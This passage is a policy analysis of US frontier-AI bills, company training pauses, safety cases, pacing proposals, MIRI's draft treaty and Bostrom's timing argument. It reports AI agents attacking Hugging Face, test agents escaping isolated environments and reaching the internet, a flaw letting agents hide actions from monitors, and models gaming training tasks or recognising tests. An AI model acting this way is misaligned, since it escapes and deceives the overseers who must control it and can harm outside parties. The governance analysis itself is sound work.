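Three bills would give federal oversight a legal basis. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill.

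| Proposal | Main duty | Internal use | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release, after checks by independent organisations | The licence is for release | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests by government evaluators, and compliance with federal safety standards | Tests come before internal use as well as release | The commerce secretary, including by emergency order |
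| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Safety plans, incident reports and independent reviews | Disclosure and audits of AI systems that help to build new models | The commerce secretary, if the July power remains |
| Anthropic's draft | Tests, safety plans, public reports and regular outside reviews | Reviews cover the developer as well as its models | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

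Like the scheme in *Certified Safe*, Schiff's licence has the advantage that a slow regulator delays the release. But the company could keep using the model in its own research during the review, so a long review might widen the gap between what the laboratory has and what outsiders know about. Independent monitors inside AI companies would help with this. In September, Schiff called them one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

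The SAFE AI Act would apply earliest in development. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before staff use it. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing and other resources go into them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for harm to third parties from model actions they did not intend.

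Most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, the tests would begin in September 2028, about six months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. The emergency orders would be available almost at once, and on this timetable they might matter more than the rest of the bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, reserves them for a "serious and immediate danger", so their use would depend on somebody recognising a warning in time.

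One practical reason for the delay is that the government would have to write standards and hire people who could apply them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. CAISI receives $15 million a year. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act proposed $100 million, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The Institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That favours the SAFE AI Act over the other two bills, which rely on private organisations.

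The FRONTIER Act would impose no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues rate it the least prescriptive of the three. However, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the July version would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the event of an "imminent catastrophic risk". *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, says that coverage depends on how much a company spends on AI research. A company could therefore come under the law before it had a product. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revision adds the rules on self-improvement, but that Obernolte has not signed on to it.

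Anthropic's draft would make it harder to stop a model than any of these bills would. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other agency could suspend the model. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind.

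Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft bill may make it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. The case of Fable 5 supports this, because the Commerce Department issued its order without asking a judge, over a jailbreak that might not have met Anthropic's standard. Anthropic could answer that a judge should review this kind of unexplained decision. Judges can issue emergency orders within days, so the high standard of proof would probably cause more delay than the hearing, since a model's abilities are hardest to prove before anyone has seen it do harm.

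The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for more than its draft contains. On 30 November he proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and independent tests with government power to block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor. In the invented case above, a 90-day wait from the end of training on 11 May would keep the model from helping to build its successor until 9 August.

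### Bills that start later, or earlier

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown after an incident. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began in a test and came mainly from an unreleased model, so the bill would have missed most or all of it.

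The bill's revenue test creates another gap. An operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, and a model has earned nothing when it first goes on sale. Unless officials treat each new version as part of an older system, the power to shut it down would not apply until long after release.

Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would intervene much earlier. Their bill, described in TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, would permanently ban superintelligence and suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department has set safety rules. It would apply to research itself, before any training run. But its definition includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, and a developer may not know whether its system does that until it has built it.

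A 2025 bill uses a simpler trigger and would apply to any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Energy Department would have to start testing such systems within 90 days of enactment. The compute threshold is easy to apply but would miss a system that takes as little compute to train as Byrnes's superintelligence.

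None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven other AI bills cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". By 4 December, 241 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models. The Democrats who take over in January may move faster, though Trump could veto their bills.

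### The case for regulating use

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (March 2026) recommends that Congress bar states from regulating AI development. It argues that development is a federal matter because companies carry it out across state lines and it affects foreign policy and national security. It also argues that fifty sets of rules would weaken American companies against foreign competitors. States could still enforce their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and decide where data centres may go.

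The framework proposes no federal rules on development to replace the state ones. It opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI and would leave oversight to existing regulators, who know their own industries, and to standards set by industry. But it asks Congress to make sure national security agencies can understand frontier models and plan for the dangers.

For many harms, there are good reasons to prefer rules on how a model is used. The same model can summarise a novel or recommend a dose of medicine, and a rule that applies during training has to anticipate both. A regulator who looks at the actual use can set a standard that suits it. Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047, criticising it for singling out the largest models without considering whether they were used in risky settings. Rules on development can also burden small firms heavily if every state writes its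 own. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, makes this argument about conflicting state laws in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

Regulators can also apply existing law sooner than new law, which legislators would first have to pass. If a bank uses a model that discriminates against borrowers, its regulator can act under powers it already has. Because many industries are adopting AI slowly, regulators using existing law will often be able to respond in time.

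The approach works badly when no user or industry is involved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not practising medicine or lending money, and no sector regulator was responsible for OpenAI's test. Criminal law against hacking generally requires intent, which is hard to prove when a company's agents do something nobody told them to do. The victim could sue for its losses, and the prospect of a lawsuit may make a developer more careful beforehand, which is the best argument about timing in favour of existing law. That argument weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets and no payment can reverse a death.

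In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft of the Great American AI Act that would have suspended state laws on model development for three years but left states free to regulate anything that happened at or after deployment (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Unlike the White House framework, the draft included federal duties for large developers. Bullock considered it the best federal proposal yet on frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

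That division is risky because of the timing argument. States could still regulate the stage at which a government has the least time to respond, but not the earlier one, where only a single federal law would apply. If that law had a gap, no state could fill it until the three years were up. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," says Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, in Keith's report. At the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic, three years would bring as much progress as six years at the old pace.

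Sponsors in Congress have since moved towards his position. Trahan's revised bill would override only state laws weaker than its own provisions, and the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would also leave stronger state laws in place. California could then keep its rules on internal use even if Congress chose to regulate only releases.

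## Limits on training and research

The laws in force in Europe and California attach duties to large training runs but allow them to go ahead. When training stopped in 2026, it was because companies chose to stop it.

### What the companies stopped

| What stopped | For how long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
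| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI's training and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Repairs, and no internet access |
| The main training run for Anthropic's next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better protection of the weights, and better alignment |

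OpenAI's summer pause followed the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. While its largest training run was on hold, OpenAI did smaller ones to see how its models behaved. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it checks, so it will keep slowing research long after the pause.

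The September pause began after an agent in training again reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its defences, and some escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and got online. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a separate review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

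Anthropic paused later than OpenAI. In mid-August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of the month it had announced a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. It later delayed its next generation of models. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress on safety is too slow. Small-scale research continues during the delay.

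Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the dates because, as Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, outsiders never saw the original schedule and will not see the run begin. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Its cost is harder to judge.

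Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. He says American developers' lead over Chinese models is usually no more than 6 to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic used to promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It withdrew that promise when it revised its safety policy in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

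Anthropic has paused some training since dropping the pledge. But under the pledge, outsiders knew in advance what would make the company pause, and they could criticise it for breaking its word. Now Anthropic decides each time whether to stop and when it has done enough to resume. Tech Trenches also dismisses a later promise to slow down only if every rival did, because one rival's refusal would release Anthropic from it.

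### Safety cases before training

A safety case requires the company to justify a training run before anything has gone wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats a full safety case as a long-term aim because it cannot yet make one as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

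The argument would have to cover the model's behaviour, its isolation and the monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the guidelines:

- Developers check the training tasks for ways to cheat, and penalise models that exploit them.
- They track how often a model recognises a test, and set a level at which the run must stop.
- Automated graders do not see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its plans.
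- Strong models try to break out of the isolated environment, and staff repair what they find.
- Records of the agents' actions go into storage that nobody can alter.

Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that a run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. That rule alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because staff responded to the 27 June alert and then let the test continue. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader system, in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before it goes to customers.

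Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the guidelines far better than current practice but inadequate for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, and would count an attempted break-out as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it.

Like a licence, a safety case delays the company if the reviewers are slow. But before a run, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so the case has to rely heavily on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation in the same month OpenAI published the guidelines. The managers with vetoes work for the company that wants the model, and an outside regulator would be harder to overrule.

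### From a pause to pacing

The 2023 open letter that the Sanders bill cites called for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4, but the leading companies did not pause. That debate is over because they have since released many stronger models.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called the letter premature. Ball (2026) explains in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too primitive to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, because they could not act coherently on their own, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to help build its successors and because of the Hugging Face attack.

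In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow development instead. His September plan had three steps: companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The November essay adds principles for a law. One would let officials block training when a model's abilities had outgrown its safeguards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

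The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks for government support for an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but leaves open when to use them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of ability is developed in a country or worldwide. The group's plan *AI 2040* put international coordination first, but the group now thinks domestic rules may be a better start.

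OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal hours after Amodei's second essay. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and these limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those are serious faults in a legal threshold. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

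### What a waiting period would achieve

Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successor. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version, which exempts work on safety and security.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests waiting periods for new models in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might speed up. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because each new generation of models has to wait, but it is modest because researchers can keep using the previous generation, which is only slightly worse.

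Amodei hopes that pacing will gain a year or two. If the time gained rose in proportion to the wait, a 90-day wait would gain about 189 days, and gaining a full year would require a wait of about 174 days. These estimates depend on a forecast of automated research that could be badly wrong, but they suggest that the proposed wait is too short for his aim.

The wait may be more useful for giving people time to examine each model. If METR is right about when Anthropic crossed its warning threshold for faster research, the company took more than three months to acknowledge it publicly. A 14-day wait would have ended long before then. Amodei's proposed law would let a regulator extend the wait, which would help if tests found something worrying near the end.

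### The draft treaty

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence an extinction risk, has made a much stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its 2025 draft, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop dangerous AI development until it could continue safely. People could keep using safe existing AI systems.

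| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed, but the developer must report it and accept monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips | Registration, in a facility that inspectors can monitor |

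Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computing as the cap allows. Without the separate limit on further training, a developer could greatly improve an existing model with reinforcement learning.

The chip limit makes the training cap easier to enforce. At the chip speed assumed earlier for the Sanders bill, a cluster of 16 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10^24 operations, so a developer trying to break the cap in a reasonable time would need a cluster large enough to require registration. But the same 16 chips could reach 10^22 operations in about 24 days, so some runs that developers ought to report would fit on hardware that nobody has to register.

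Inspectors would track chips from the factory to the data centre and check how the chips were being used there. They would need verification methods like those Ansari rated, several of which do not exist yet. Until they do, the coalition could rely on more intrusive inspections, or switch off chips whose use it could not check.

The draft also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research on training a large model across many small, scattered clusters would be an example, since it could let developers get around the chip limit.

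Without limits on research, the cap would weaken every year. If better methods keep halving the computing needed every eight months, a training run of 10^24 operations could match one that uses 10^26 today in about 4.5 years. At MIRI's central estimate of a 20-fold gain a year, that would take about 18 months. Both rates come from a period when researchers could run large experiments, so progress under the treaty would probably be slower.

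The team believes its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. It concedes that governments lack the political will, and that better AI or new ways of developing it could make the treaty less effective. Byrnes's imagined system is one example. Training it would take about 2 × 10^22 operations, so its developers would have to report the run, but its ten H100s would be too few to require registration. The treaty would then depend on the developers reporting themselves or on somebody informing on them.

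### The overhang objection

A common argument against pausing is that progress would catch up as soon as the pause ended. If a law stopped only large training runs, companies could keep buying chips and improving their methods. At the rates used earlier for data centres, chips and methods together improve by a factor of about 9.3 a year.

| Length of pause | Possible jump at the end |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.09 times |
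| Six weeks | 1.29 times |
| One year | 9.3 times |
| Two years | 86 times |

These are upper estimates, because they assume that chips and methods improve as fast as usual during the pause and that developers can use all the gains immediately. A pause of a few weeks creates little overhang. After a two-year pause, developers could train a model far beyond the last one without building any in between. Society would have had two more years to prepare, but it would get no warning signs from intermediate models and could have very little time to respond after the pause.

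This is a strong objection to a pause that stops only training and then ends all at once. Supporters can avoid much of the problem by raising the cap in steps. For example, an 86-fold jump could be divided into eight equal steps of about 1.75 times each, with time to test the models after each step. MIRI's draft would also slow the build-up by restricting research and monitoring the supply of chips. And companies would have less reason to buy chips if they did not expect to use them soon.

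A future government might still abandon the steps under pressure from companies with idle chips. The overhang would then be larger than if there had been no pause, although people would have had more time to work on safety.

### Rivals and hidden research

A country that paused alone for a year could lose most or all of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Amodei therefore combines pacing with export controls meant to keep Chinese developers behind. The MIRI team wants China to join the agreement, which would make the lead less important but require both governments to trust the inspections. The two plans partly conflict, because China has less reason to cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to keep it behind.

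Companies' fear of rivals can be partly self-fulfilling. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing there itself, even if it also encourages better safety practices. OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks without falling out of the race. They are weak evidence that it could stop for a year, which would set it back much further.

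Companies could agree to slow down together, but this may count as collusion under competition law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027. A law or court order requiring companies to slow down would reduce the legal risk because they would be complying with the state. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders approve its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it would rather work on policies for the whole industry, which would also apply to its competitors.

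Limits can also make research harder to see. OpenAI and Anthropic both continued smaller experiments during their pauses. They need some of these to make their models safer, but small experiments can also produce methods that make the next large run more powerful. Under a treaty, researchers might move to a country outside it or work secretly on small clusters, and Byrnes doubts officials could stop them.

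Enforcement would have to be extensive, because the world's 15 million H100-equivalents could make up more than 900,000 clusters of 16. Most of these chips are in large data centres, so inspectors could cover much of the total without visiting every small owner, but the remaining chips would be the most useful to anyone training a model in secret. Enforcing the ban on research would be even more intrusive, because officials might have to question scientists and read unpublished work. They would also have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary computer science.

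Gundlach and colleagues found that some important methods help mainly at large scale. If that remains true, a researcher working secretly with a few chips could not easily test the most valuable ideas or benefit much from them. A cap on computing would then limit research without anyone having to review papers. It would do much less to limit research on methods designed for small machines.

### Bostrom on when to pause

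In his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom asks when a delay would do the most good for people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Superintelligence could kill everyone, but it might also cure diseases and ageing, and many people will die waiting for it.

His simplest calculation compares average remaining lifespans. Suppose people have 40 years left without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it arrives safely and ends ageing. If p is the chance that it kills everyone, building it gives a longer expected life when:

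(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below about 97%. Waiting may lower the risk, so it does not follow that anyone should build superintelligence immediately at a 97% risk.

In a simplified example of the trade-off, the risk is 20% today and 1% of the people now alive die each year. Waiting a year then lowers their chance of living to see a good outcome by about 0.8 percentage points (1% of 80%). The delay is worthwhile if safety research during that year reduces the risk by more than this, so a five-point reduction would justify waiting but a half-point reduction would not.

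Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to move quickly until the system exists and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Amodei objected to the 2023 letter for a similar reason, as he thought researchers could learn little from the models of that time. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

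The result depends heavily on counting only people alive now. If future generations count as well, extinction would be a far greater loss than a few decades of delay. Bostrom himself argued this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), calculating that, on a utilitarian view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The figure of 1,400 years is also speculative, and people who care more about their children's survival than about living for centuries may accept a longer wait even if they ignore future generations.

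A pause just before deployment is difficult in practice because the system is then at its most valuable and rivals may be close behind. The developer must also keep the system contained while researchers study it. If Byrnes is right that superintelligence could arrive during ordinary testing, perhaps within days, the developers might not recognise when to pause. Bostrom's late pause would be more realistic with slower progress and better containment, but officials would need the power to order it before the system was finished.
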